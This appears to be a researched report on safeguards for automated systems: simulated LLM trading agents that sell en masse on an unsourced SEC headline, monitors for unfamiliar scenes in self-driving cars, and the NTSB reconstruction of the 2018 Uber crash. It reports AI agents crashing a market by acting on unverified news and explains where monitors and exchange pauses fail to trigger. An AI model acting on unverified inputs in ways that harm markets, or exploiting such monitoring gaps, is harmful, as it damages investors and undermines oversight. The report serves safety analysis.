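Wang and Saxena tested Luna (OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna), DeepSeek (deepseek-v4-flash) and Gemini (Google's gemini-3.5-flash) on 108 market snapshots, showing each model every snapshot three times. Each snapshot listed a stock's recent prices and described a position of 300 shares, which the agent had either just bought or was holding at a 3% loss. Half of the snapshots also included an unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The snapshots covered every combination of three stocks, nine recent price changes (from a 6% fall to a 6% rise), the two positions, and headline or no headline. The model had to answer buy, sell or hold, with a number of shares.

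DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the headline, and Luna sold in 77% of cases. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of the position. Luna and DeepSeek also usually sold when the headline instead reported a lower profit forecast or the chief executive's resignation. A longer prompt, in which analysts summarised the data and a risk manager urged caution, did not change this.

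Without a headline, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek sold in eight of nine cases when the price had fallen 6% and the position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just bought the shares, but sometimes sold if the position was at a loss. An agent that behaves like Luna can start a crash by selling on news, but it cannot deepen a crash already under way, because it does not react to prices.

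### A market with up to 800 agents

In the simulated market, one asset, worth a constant $100, trades for an hour in one-second steps. Selling lowers the price, and each share sold lowers it more when the market has recently been volatile. "Value traders" push the price back towards $100 by buying 80 shares a second for every dollar it falls below $100. If someone sells 200 shares a second, the price settles near $97.50, where the value traders buy 2.5 × 80 = 200 shares a second.

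Each agent manages 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, at staggered times. Wang and Saxena took this interval from TradingAgents, a popular open-source design that needed more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration. The simulated agents buy or sell with the probabilities measured in the snapshots, and an agent that decides to sell puts its whole position in one order. Wang and Saxena ran every setting 50 times with up to 800 agents. They used the same 50 sequences of random price noise in each setting so that luck would not explain a difference between two safeguards.

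A shock arrives after ten minutes. It can be the false headline, which by itself lowers the price by only 0.1%, or a program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes. The largest shock is an outside crash, in which a program sells 220,000 shares in five minutes and the price falls about as far as US shares did in the flash crash of 2010. The table gives the average deepest price fall when 400 agents trade as DeepSeek did.

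| Safeguard | False headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no safeguard | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze on new orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit that halts the agent, with a position cap | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

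The 400 agents together hold 120,000 shares, as many as the sell program sells. But after the headline they sell most of these shares within about four minutes instead of ten. With sales of 500 shares a second, the value traders' rule would hold the price near $93.75. The simulated price falls further, probably because the 300-share orders arrive unevenly and move the price more once the market is volatile.

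The headline crash hardly depends on which model the agents use, since all three models sell on the news. The price falls by 5% or more in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, in 92% with 200, and in all runs with 300. The outside crash depends much more on the model. Gemini agents deepen it only to 10.8%, and Luna agents leave it at 9.2%.

### Freezing orders without asking the model

The most effective single safeguard blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls within one minute by more than three standard deviations of its normal one-minute change. The agents' software applies this rule without querying the model. If the simulation's random noise alone sets the normal level, a fall of less than 25 cents on a $100 stock is enough. The first few sales therefore trigger the block before most of the agents' orders arrive. The rule cuts the headline fall to 1.1% and removes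 the agents' effect on the other two shocks.

Requiring a second source for news works even better against the false headline but doesn't help with the other shocks, in which the agents react to prices. When the agents use DeepSeek, a faster model, and decide every 60 seconds, they sell into the outside crash sooner and deepen it to 35.9%.

The freeze also triggers when nothing is wrong, because the agents' own trades can move the price enough to set it off. Wang and Saxena counted these false halts in simulated hours without a shock:

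| 400 agents trading as | False halts per calm hour at three standard deviations | At five standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Luna agents do not trade in a calm hour. At five standard deviations, the freeze and the loss limit together still keep every fall within 1.5 percentage points of the level without agents.

Wang and Saxena describe the rule's drawback as a few false halts, which seems fair for DeepSeek but understates the problem for Gemini. If each freeze lasts its full ten minutes, Gemini agents lose about 24 minutes of every calm hour at the tighter threshold and 15 at the looser one. An operator under commercial pressure might well switch off such a rule. A firm would therefore have to set the threshold for its own agents and check it again after changing the model.

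### Why the exchange pause did not start

Wang and Saxena also simulated Limit Up-Limit Down, the US rule that pauses trading in a stock when its price stays at the edge of a moving band. The false headline did not trigger a pause in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents.

The band follows the average price of the previous five minutes, and the agents' orders arrive over about four minutes. If the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, the five-minute average is then $96.80, and the lower edge of a 5% band is about $91.96, just below the price. The price is further above the lower edge at every earlier point in the fall. An 8% loss can pass without triggering a pause because the average falls along with the price.

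The pause worked better in the outside crash, which is faster. It started twice per run and limited the fall to 12.9%, compared with 17.3% without it. That is still deeper than the 9.2% fall in a market without agents. Exchanges designed the band to stop abrupt jumps, such as the one-cent trades of 2010, so it did not malfunction when it missed a four-minute slide, but a firm that runs many similar agents cannot count on the exchange to stop them.

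### Halting an agent or selling its position

The loss limit in the table stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position. The loss is calculated from the broker's prices, so nothing the model reads or writes can change the calculation. The limit is less effective than the freeze against the headline, because the agents sell before any of them has lost 3%. The price still falls by 5% or more in 6% of runs. In the outside crash, the limit removes the agents' effect entirely, because agents that have reached it cannot add to the selling.

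Many investors use a different kind of loss limit, called a stop-loss, which sells the position when the loss reaches a set level. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents a stop-loss at the same 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

Each stop-loss sale lowers the price, which triggers other agents' stop-losses. Suppose agents bought at $101, $100 and $99, with stop-losses near $98, $97 and $96. If the price dips to $98, the agents that paid $101 sell. Their orders push the price down to $97, where the agents that paid $100 sell, and those sales in turn trigger the stop-losses at $96. Stop-losses also act without waiting for the model's next decision, which probably explains much of the damage. The value traders can absorb 120,000 shares at a moderate discount over several minutes, but not within seconds. The freeze did not help because stop-loss orders bypassed it, and the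 price collapsed in all 150 runs of the outside crash.

Funds that closed their positions in August 2007 likewise added to one another's losses. The simulation isolates this effect because both versions use the same agents and the same 3% threshold, and differ only in the response.

The comparison favours halting in that the asset is always worth $100, so an agent that keeps its shares gets its money back when the price recovers. Wang and Saxena therefore also simulated true bad news, in which the asset's value drops by 8%. Without safeguards, the agents' sales pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who simply held their shares. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

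This answers the worry that a halt traps people in a falling stock, at least for a single 8% drop and investors who have not borrowed. Investors who have borrowed may have to sell anyway when the lender demands repayment, and those whose stock is heading for zero would rather sell. A stop-loss can still make sense for a single small investor, because selling 300 shares hardly moves the market, but it becomes dangerous when thousands of accounts run similar agents with similar triggers. It then seems better to make the halt automatic and decide separately whether to sell, with time to spread the orders out.

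### How much depends on the simulated market

Wang and Saxena chose the market's settings rather than fitting them to a real stock's trading records. In their market, selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, a drop they compare to that of a thinly traded stock. A market five times as deep needs about 1,500 agents, rather than 400, to produce the same headline crash, so the figure of 400 means little without the market's depth.

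In 14 of 15 settings, 400 agents crashed the market after the headline in every run. In the other setting, each agent had its own decision interval of one to ten minutes, and only 13% of runs crashed. That setting may be more realistic than the main one, because real agents do not share a clock. With 600 agents, however, 97% of its runs crashed. The amplification of the smaller sell program is less consistent across settings. In a market with twice as many value traders, 400 agents deepened the fall only from 1.3% to 2.2%. In all 15 settings, the freeze and the loss limit together kept the price within 1.1 percentage points of its path without agents.

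The agents are also much simpler than real ones. Each trades a single stock and sells everything in one order. When 200 agents split each sale into four orders, the headline no longer caused a crash, although it still did with 400. In another check, Luna made the agents' decisions live after the headline, using prices that the agents' own sales had moved. With 200 agents, 9 of 10 runs ended in a crash, the same share as with the measured probabilities.

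A more serious limitation is that the simulated value traders always buy when the price is low, whereas many market makers withdrew in 2010. A freeze that triggers after a tiny fall also blocks agents that would have bought. This does little harm as long as the value traders keep buying, but it could deepen a fall in a market where agents supply much of the buying. The paper is a preprint, so other researchers may still find problems that its own checks missed.

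Mixing the three models among 400 agents reduced the outside crash from 17.3% to 12.8%, mainly because Luna's agents ignore prices. The headline crash still happened in every run. This gives limited support to Nagaraj and Lee's advice that firms should depend less on any single model. Using different models helps only if they react differently to the event.

### Limits outside the model in published agents

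A limit outside the model is ordinary code that can block an order regardless of the model's output. Wang and Saxena looked for such limits in 15 academic designs for trading agents, seven of which have official code releases. None of the papers describes a way to interrupt trading without waiting for the model, and none of the seven releases enforces a stop-loss, a position cap or a limit on total losses outside the model. In TradingAgents, the only stop-loss is a field in a report that the model fills in. FinAgent's code contains a stop-loss strategy that the program never runs.

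Some papers describe protections that their code lacks. The paper on QuantAgent describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither. FinMem has a cautious mode that its developers left switched off. A firm that chose one of these designs because of its published safeguards would need to check that the code runs them.

An AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did much of the reading for this audit. It examined each release three times, and its runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. It had Wang and Saxena's ratings of the papers, which may have influenced its own. A separate automated search found that none of the releases can send an order to a broker.

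These programs are research prototypes, and their developers may have seen no need for trading limits. The lack of limits matters once someone connects one of the programs to a brokerage account. US brokers must still check every order under the Market Access Rule, but a $30,000 sale (300 shares at $100) would pass any ordinary size limit. Like the small orders at Knight Capital, these sales do harm only in large numbers. But they come from many separate customers, so a limit on one customer's orders would not stop them.

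### Official warnings and actual use

Bank of England officials warned about such agents several times in 2026. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, discussed them in a 30 June speech, *Agents of change* (2026). According to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, she said that agents could amplify volatility if they respond to the same triggers in similar ways, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to study herding among agents. Breeden also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to check every action an agent takes, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026).

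One measure under consideration is a market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In the simulation, the false headline never set off the single-stock pause, which suggests that such a switch would need a different trigger from today's exchange pauses. A market-wide halt would also stop the people and firms who might otherwise buy. Wang and Saxena's safeguards use only prices and positions, which a broker can observe, so a broker could apply them to its customers' agents and leave the rest of the market open.

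Officials disagree more about when to write new rules than about the risk. Breeden signalled a need for rules specific to AI. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote in September that testing and credible points of intervention should come before regulation, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. In the United States, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions in June about herding and correlated decisions by AI agents at brokerages.

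The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, returned to the subject in November. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that one of its members, Jonathan Hall, said trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers. The committee's own assessment that month considered many agents at different institutions responding to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

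These warnings concern what could happen as use grows. A survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52% of finance firms already use agentic AI. But according to a report carried by Euronext, Breeden said that in trading, firms mostly use it for lower-risk operational tasks. Gong (2026) likewise expects agents to work mainly under human supervision and within set limits in the near term (*AI Agents in Financial Markets*).

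Retail investors may give their agents more freedom. The American broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, and in July it announced that all its US customers could let an agent trade options. Wang and Saxena note that the 1,500 agents needed to crash their deeper simulated market equal about 1% of those accounts, though all 1,500 would have to trade one stock on one model's decisions. That total does not show how many agents hold the same stock, which model they use or how much money they manage.

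## Detecting unfamiliar objects and conditions on the road

A self-driving car has to infer what is in front of it from sensor data, whereas a broker can apply a loss limit directly to numerical prices and positions. The car's software gives an answer even when its training data contained nothing similar. For example, a classifier with three classes (pedestrian, cyclist and car) will assign a horse to one of them. Engineers therefore add monitors that estimate whether the software's output is reliable. Some check measurable conditions such as rain, and others look for signs that an image is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data.

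### Checking rain, speed and location

The most direct monitor compares current conditions with the car's operational design domain (ODD). Suppose a company designs a car for speeds up to 45 mph, rain up to 4 mm an hour and one mapped part of a city. The monitor then raises an alert if

rain > 4 mm/h, or speed > 45 mph, or position outside the mapped area

An engineer can test each condition separately, and Dario and colleagues note that rule-based monitors like this one lend themselves to verification and certification.

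An operational design domain (ODD) monitor can check only conditions that someone has listed and a sensor can measure. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the ODD required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the image records contained no weather data, so the monitor could check only the aircraft's position and angle. Faults in the car can also produce unfamiliar data that a monitor cannot detect from rules about roads or weather. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras and worn, vibrating sensor mountings among the causes.

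### Scores for unfamiliar images

Several methods give each image a score and raise an alert when the score crosses a threshold. The simplest uses the classifier's own confidence. For each class *i*, the network computes a raw score z(i), and it converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

The monitor raises an alert if the network's highest class probability is too low. This works when an unfamiliar object causes the network to spread probability across several classes. But the probabilities only compare the classes with one another, so weak evidence for every class can still produce a high probability for one of them.

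The energy score uses the same raw scores but keeps their overall size:

E = −ln Σ exp(z(j))

High energy means weak evidence for all the classes together. In this invented example, the confidence check treats a pedestrian and a horse alike, while an energy threshold of −4 separates them:

| Object | Raw scores for pedestrian, cyclist, car | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 6, 2, 1 | 97.6% | −6.0 |
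| Horse | 2, −2, −3 | 97.6% | −2.0 |

The energy score fails if the network happens to give the horse a high raw score, which nothing in its training rules out.

Other monitors look at the network's features, the list of numbers *f* that an inner layer computes from the image. With the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these features in the training data, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

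D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

This measures distance in units of normal variation. A shift of 3 is three standard deviations in a feature that usually varies by 1, but only 0.6 in a feature that usually varies by 5. A related method measures the distance to the nearest training images and doesn't assume the data has a particular overall shape. Both methods can miss a strange object if the network never learned features that distinguish it from ordinary ones.

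An engineer can also train several models and measure how much they disagree. If model *m* gives probability p(m) that an object is a pedestrian, and the average over M models is p̄, the disagreement is the variance

V = (1/M) Σ (p(m) − p̄)²

If five models output 95%, 90%, 85%, 20% and 10%, their average is 60% and the standard deviation is 37 percentage points. The average would also be 60% if all five output 60%, as they might for a distant figure of a familiar kind, but the standard deviation would be zero. Running five networks takes more computing power than running one, and models trained on the same images may all make the same mistake.

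Reconstruction error needs no classifier. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. The monitor adds up the squared differences between the original pixels x and the rebuilt ones x̂:

error = Σ (x − x̂)²

An autoencoder trained on images of ordinary roads should reconstruct asphalt accurately but a sofa lying on the road poorly, so a large reconstruction error can indicate an unfamiliar object. However, the error is summed over pixels, so a small but dangerous object may add less to it than harmless glare or foliage.

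Dario and colleagues would call only the last of these methods OOD monitoring, because it examines the input alone. An odd value inside the driving model can come from an unusual image or from a misreading of an ordinary one. A car may need to be careful in both cases, but the engineers who investigate the alert need to know which one occurred to decide whether to collect new data or fix the model.

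A car can also measure the errors in its forecasts of where other road users will go, because it soon observes where they went. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) looks for a lasting change in these errors, much as the CUSUM test looks for a lasting fall in a fund's returns. It evaluates monitors by their detection delay and the average time until a false alarm. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) uses the same two measures and notes that stricter control of false alarms often lengthens the delay.

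### Vision-language models on driving images

A truck carrying traffic lights consists of familiar objects, so a monitor that looks for unusual objects may miss it. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, can assess whether the objects belong together.

Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, tested this on real road images from CODA, a collection of difficult driving scenes. An image counted as anomalous if familiar elements appeared in an unexpected combination that could endanger the car. The anomaly could involve the street, signs and signals, moving objects, or weather and light. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, proposed the labels, and two people reviewed and corrected 5,078 of them. Brusnicki and colleagues set aside 1,020 images for testing, balanced between anomalous and normal, and used the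 rest to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model.

The table gives the results. The false-alarm rates follow from the published accuracy and detection rates if exactly half of the test images were normal.

| Method | Anomalous images detected | Normal images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one yes-or-no question | 62% | 16% |
| Gemini, told to examine each aspect of the scene | 94% | 38% |
| Gemini, written descriptions first, with tuned prompts | 90% | 14% |
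| Qwen, after training on the labelled images | 91% | 3% |

Gemini detected far more anomalies when told to examine each aspect of the scene, but its false alarms more than doubled. Training the small model reduced both missed anomalies and false alarms, and it needed 0.08 seconds per image, compared with almost 18 seconds for the slowest Gemini method. The result is impressive, but part of the small model's score may reflect Gemini's labeling patterns, because Gemini drafted the labels for both training and testing. The normal images also came from a collection of difficult scenes, so the false-alarm rate could differ on an ordinary commute.

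Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) had much weaker results on video in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*. They used 224 clips from practice material for the British hazard perception test for learner drivers. Every two seconds, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B received five images covering five seconds and classified them as "Anomaly", "Normal" or "Unknown". It had no training on these clips. It detected 51 of 66 hazards (77%) but also flagged 84 of 180 normal cases (47%). The clips are scripted, and Runwal and colleagues warn that false alarms could be more common in everyday driving.

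They also compressed the model to make it run faster. One form of compression did well on still images but cut the detection rate on video to 11%. A company that compresses a monitor to fit a car's computer therefore has to retest the compressed version on the kind of input it will receive.

### Three monitors on an aircraft's landing camera

In their runway experiment, Dario and colleagues also tested three monitors one at a time. The experiment concerns aircraft, and its error rates do not transfer to cars, but it is useful here because they counted a detection only if the model's output was wrong.

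The ODD check covered position and angle, and the OOD check covered brightness and three other image properties. Another monitor used the internal values that the runway detector had computed for its correct detections in training. It grouped similar values, recorded the range of each group, and rejected a new detection if its values fell outside all the ranges.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected, share of all images | Correct outputs rejected, share of all images |
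|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% |

The detector was wrong on about 20% of the images, and each monitor on its own caught less than a quarter of those errors. The monitor of internal values rejected about 1.7 correct outputs for every error it caught, compared with more than three for each of the other two. Together, the three monitors caught almost as many errors as the sum of what each caught alone, so they were catching mostly different errors.

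The ranking changed when Dario and colleagues added blur, fog, noise and extra brightness to the images. In medium fog, the detector was wrong on 26% of images. The OOD monitor caught about three-quarters of these errors, and the monitor of internal values caught about a fifth. But the OOD monitor also rejected correct outputs on 59% of all images. With medium or heavy noise, it caught every error by rejecting every image. Rejecting everything might be right if the camera has failed, but it doesn't help decide which images are still usable. With one kind of medium blur, the OOD monitor caught only 6 percentage points of a 39% error rate, presumably because that blur hardly changed the four properties it measured.

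### False alarms in an hour of driving

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms because a camera takes so many pictures. At 10 images a second, a monitor judges 36,000 images an hour. If it wrongly flags 5% of them, it raises

36,000 × 0.05 = 1,800 false alarms an hour

To raise only one false alarm in 1,000 hours, its false-alarm rate would have to be

1 / (36,000 × 1,000) ≈ 0.000000028

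or about 3 in 100 million images. A fleet of 1,000 cars on the road would then still have one false alarm every hour. The trained model of Brusnicki and colleagues, with a rate of about 3%, would raise about 1,150 an hour in each car if it did as well on ordinary roads as in the test.

Most of these alerts would be false because real anomalies are rare. If 1 image in 10,000 showed an anomaly, the trained model would detect 91% of the anomalies but also flag 3% of the other images, so only about one alert in 350 would be genuine. Acting on every alert would then be worthwhile only if a correct response prevented about 350 times as much harm as a needless response causes. Slowing down slightly might meet that condition in some places, but braking hard in traffic probably would not.

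A detector can seem more reliable in testing than it would be in use if anomalies are more common in the test set than on real roads. Runwal and colleagues tested a model on road photographs, 79% of which showed damage. They report that 83% of its alerts were correct and conclude that it meets their target of 80%. But the model also flagged 38% of the undamaged roads. If only 1% of the photographs had shown damage, about 1% of its alerts would have been correct at the same error rates. On the hazard clips, where anomalies were less common than in the photographs, 38% of alerts were correct.

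Monitors tuned to raise fewer false alarms also detect fewer anomalies, and the size of this trade-off differs between monitors. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) describes a monitor for vehicle fleets that detects 53% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 23% at a rate of 1%. The trade-off is steeper for a monitor of three-dimensional object detection in *TRIM* (2026). Its false-alarm rate is 24% when it catches half of the cases it should flag, and 76% when it catches 95%.

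A threshold that suits one place may also fail in another. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested detectors on surveillance video, which is easier than driving because the camera usually stays still. Detectors tuned on one collection of videos did no better than chance on another.

Runwal and colleagues propose that a car wait for several alerts in a row before starting an emergency stop, which filters out brief errors. If each image had an independent 5% chance of a false alert, six in a row would occur with probability 0.05⁶, or about 1.6 in 100 million. The rule would meet the target of one false alarm in 1,000 hours, with a delay of about half a second.

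But successive images are not independent, because a reflection that sets off the monitor is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose the monitor still flags 5% of all images, but after one false alert the next image has a 90% chance of triggering another. The table counts each unbroken run of alerts as one false alarm.

| Alerts required in a row | False alarms if images are independent | False alarms if alerts tend to persist |
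|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,710 an hour | 180 an hour |
| 3 | about 4 an hour | 146 an hour |
| 6 | 1 in about 1,900 hours | 106 an hour |

With persistent alerts, limiting false alarms to one in 1,000 hours would require about 116 alerts in a row. That would take nearly 12 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 155 metres.

The 90% figure is invented, but research on driving monitors confirms the pattern. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that one harmless situation produces several false alarms in a row, so it counts events instead of images. In *TRIM*, using eight successive images instead of one reduced a monitor's false-alarm rate only from 83% to 77% when it was set to catch 95% of cases. A second sensor with different weaknesses, such as radar, would probably help more than another image from the same camera.

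Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. The collision-risk study used 50 minutes of driving for validation, which it describes as too little to measure a rate of one false alarm per hour. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a company would need about 3,000 hours of driving without a false alarm.

### Harmless novelty and familiar danger

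In these experiments, a false alarm is usually an alert about a normal scene. On the road, a monitor can also interrupt the car unnecessarily after correctly detecting something unfamiliar. A new mural or an oddly shaped van may resemble nothing in the training data, but the car only needs to drive past it.

Danger can also come from objects that the car's software knows well. *SENSE-VAD* (Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz, 2026) presents a test built around such scenes, including a child running away from an adult and a dog leaving its owner. The child's speed and path may be ordinary, and the danger lies in the relation between the child and the adult. Most of the clips come from a driving simulator, and a few were staged on real roads.

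Nguyen and colleagues tested 11 methods, and none scored above 57% on a measure where random guessing gives 50%. One method, which predicts the next video image and treats a large error as a sign of trouble, scored 45%. They attribute this to the ordinary movement in these scenes, which produces few large prediction errors.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 220 images with an anomaly and 80 without. When asked whether anything in the scene was dangerous or unusual, the model reported danger in every image. Across four different questions, it flagged 68% of the anomalous images and 76% of the normal ones. The researchers conclude that better prompts alone cannot fix this. Four questions and one small model are too little evidence for that conclusion, but the result does show that a model that describes scenes fluently may not give useful alarms.

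The right response to an unusual object also depends on what the object means. A car should drive past a stop sign printed on a billboard but stop for a charged fire hose lying across its lane. An alert that only flags an object as unfamiliar does not tell the car whether to stop or drive on.

### Predicting mistakes instead of novelty

Some researchers therefore argue that a monitor should predict whether the driving software will fail. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to recognise images in which an object detector misses at least one person. The monitor turns the detector's internal features into a list of numbers *a*, and the features from a general-purpose vision model into a list *b*. It then calculates how closely the two point in the same direction:

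s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value near 1 means that the two models' features agree, and a low value triggers an alert.

The monitor was tested on everyday photographs rather than driving footage. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. Three standard out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods, set to the same rate, raised the figure only to about 65%. On these photographs, an image's unfamiliarity was almost useless for predicting whether the detector would miss someone.

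The comparison favours the new monitor because it learned from examples of the detector's failures, while the standard methods learned only from images without failures. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this and add a fairer test, in which a monitor that learned from the same failures but used only the general-purpose model's features reached 69.1%. Replacing the formula above with an ordinary learned classifier lowered the result by less than one point, so most of the advantage seems to come from combining both models' features with examples of real failures.

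The failure monitor's advantage shrank on unfamiliar kinds of image. In rain, snow and fog, it raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%, compared with 68.3% for the best OOD method. On sketches, two OOD methods did better than the failure monitor. This agrees with the runway experiment, where the monitor of internal values was more efficient on normal images and the OOD monitor caught far more errors in fog. A car probably needs both kinds of monitor, because examples of past failures don't cover conditions that nobody has recorded.

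*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks the car's behaviour instead of its perception. A vision-language model watches part of a clip and decides whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait. The monitor compares this answer with what the car did. If a car stops on a motorway for a stop sign on a billboard, the monitor raises an alert because the expected action is "continue", but it raises none if the car drives past.

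On 235 computer-generated clips, the method detected 77% of wrong actions, compared with 54% when the same model judged the video in one step. It also raised false alarms from 7% to 12%. One version of the method detected 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are usually more dangerous. That version took a median of 47 seconds per clip on a powerful processor, so it could help engineers review recorded drives but could not stop a car in time. Even a much faster version could detect a wrong action only after the car had begun it.

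A monitor that predicts failures well may still raise too many false alarms to justify interrupting the system. *RESCUE* (2026) calculated the break-even point for simulated robot arms that stop and start again after an alarm. One monitor detected 88% of failures, but stopping was worthwhile only if the false alarm rate stayed below about 1%, and the actual rate was 7%. The limit for a car would be different and would vary with the road, since a needless stop is far worse in a fast lane than on an empty street.

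### Monitors in use

Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, offers a rare chance to examine a monitor already in use on the road. Its driving model predicts the probability that the system will soon disengage, at five time horizons. *BATON* (2026) recovered these predictions from vehicle logs and compared them with moments when drivers took over. On a scale where guessing would score 0.12 and perfect prediction 1, openpilot's predictions scored 0.29. A fairly simple model trained for the task in the same study scored 0.77 on the same drives. The test set had only five routes, and openpilot's developers may not have designed the prediction to anticipate driver takeovers.

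On the whole test set, the best new model caught 28% of takeovers when the researchers allowed one false alarm per hour. Half of its warnings came about three seconds before the takeover, the longest lead time the test allowed. A takeover is an imperfect sign of failure, because drivers also take over when they want to change their route.

Owners and regulators can observe some of what commercial monitors do. Tesla's driver-assistance software, for instance, is meant to warn the driver when poor visibility affects its cameras. Recalls also make some missed detections public. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after some had driven into closed construction zones, an example that Nguyen and colleagues use to argue for a separate warning system. But owners and regulators can't tell from a list of missed detections how many false alarms a monitor raises, and a company could prevent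 the next miss by accepting many more false alarms.

The error rates in this research come from public images, simulations, generated video and openpilot's logs, not from the monitors of driverless fleets. To judge a fleet's monitor in the same way, an outsider would need to know the number of alerts per hour, the share that were justified, what the car did after each alert, and which failures came without one. The company would also have to report the hours driven in each condition, because a low alert rate on dry suburban streets is weak evidence of how the monitor performs in a city centre in the rain.

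## Uber, Tesla and the human supervisor as the last safeguard

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an automated driving system that it was still developing, and it employed a person in the driver's seat to take over when the software made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report is a rare public record of what a self-driving car's software detected before it failed.

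### How the software lost track of a pedestrian

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at about 44 mph. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions. Whenever it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay still. Although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane, it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel alongside the car.

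The table's right-hand column is a calculation of what could have happened if an alert had sounded at first detection and the operator had braked fully three seconds later.

| Seconds before impact | What happened | With an alert at first detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | Alert sounds, with the car about 107 metres away |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser sensing) labels her an unknown object | Operator looks up |
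| 4.2 to 2.7 | Label switches between vehicle and unknown object | Operator sees Herzberg |
| 2.6 | Label changes to bicycle | Operator brakes, about 50 metres away |
| 1.5 | Label returns to unknown object, and the car plans to steer around her | Car is slowing |
| 1.2 | Label returns to bicycle, now in the car's path, and the software suppresses braking | Car is slowing |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends, and the first alert sounds | Car has stopped more than 25 metres short |
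| 0.02 | Operator starts to steer away | |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | No collision |

Three seconds is a realistic response time for this operator. About 19 minutes earlier, she had taken control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging, even though her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection.

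But 5.6 seconds before impact, the software classified Herzberg as a vehicle outside the car's path, which did not warrant an alert. An alert for every such object would sound almost constantly. The software first detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a three-second response. A useful alert therefore depended on predicting her path correctly.

### A one-second delay before hard braking

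Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s², about 0.7 g, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this delay began.

Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms could cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. This was a reasonable concern. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed sudden braking.

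After that second had passed, the software braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

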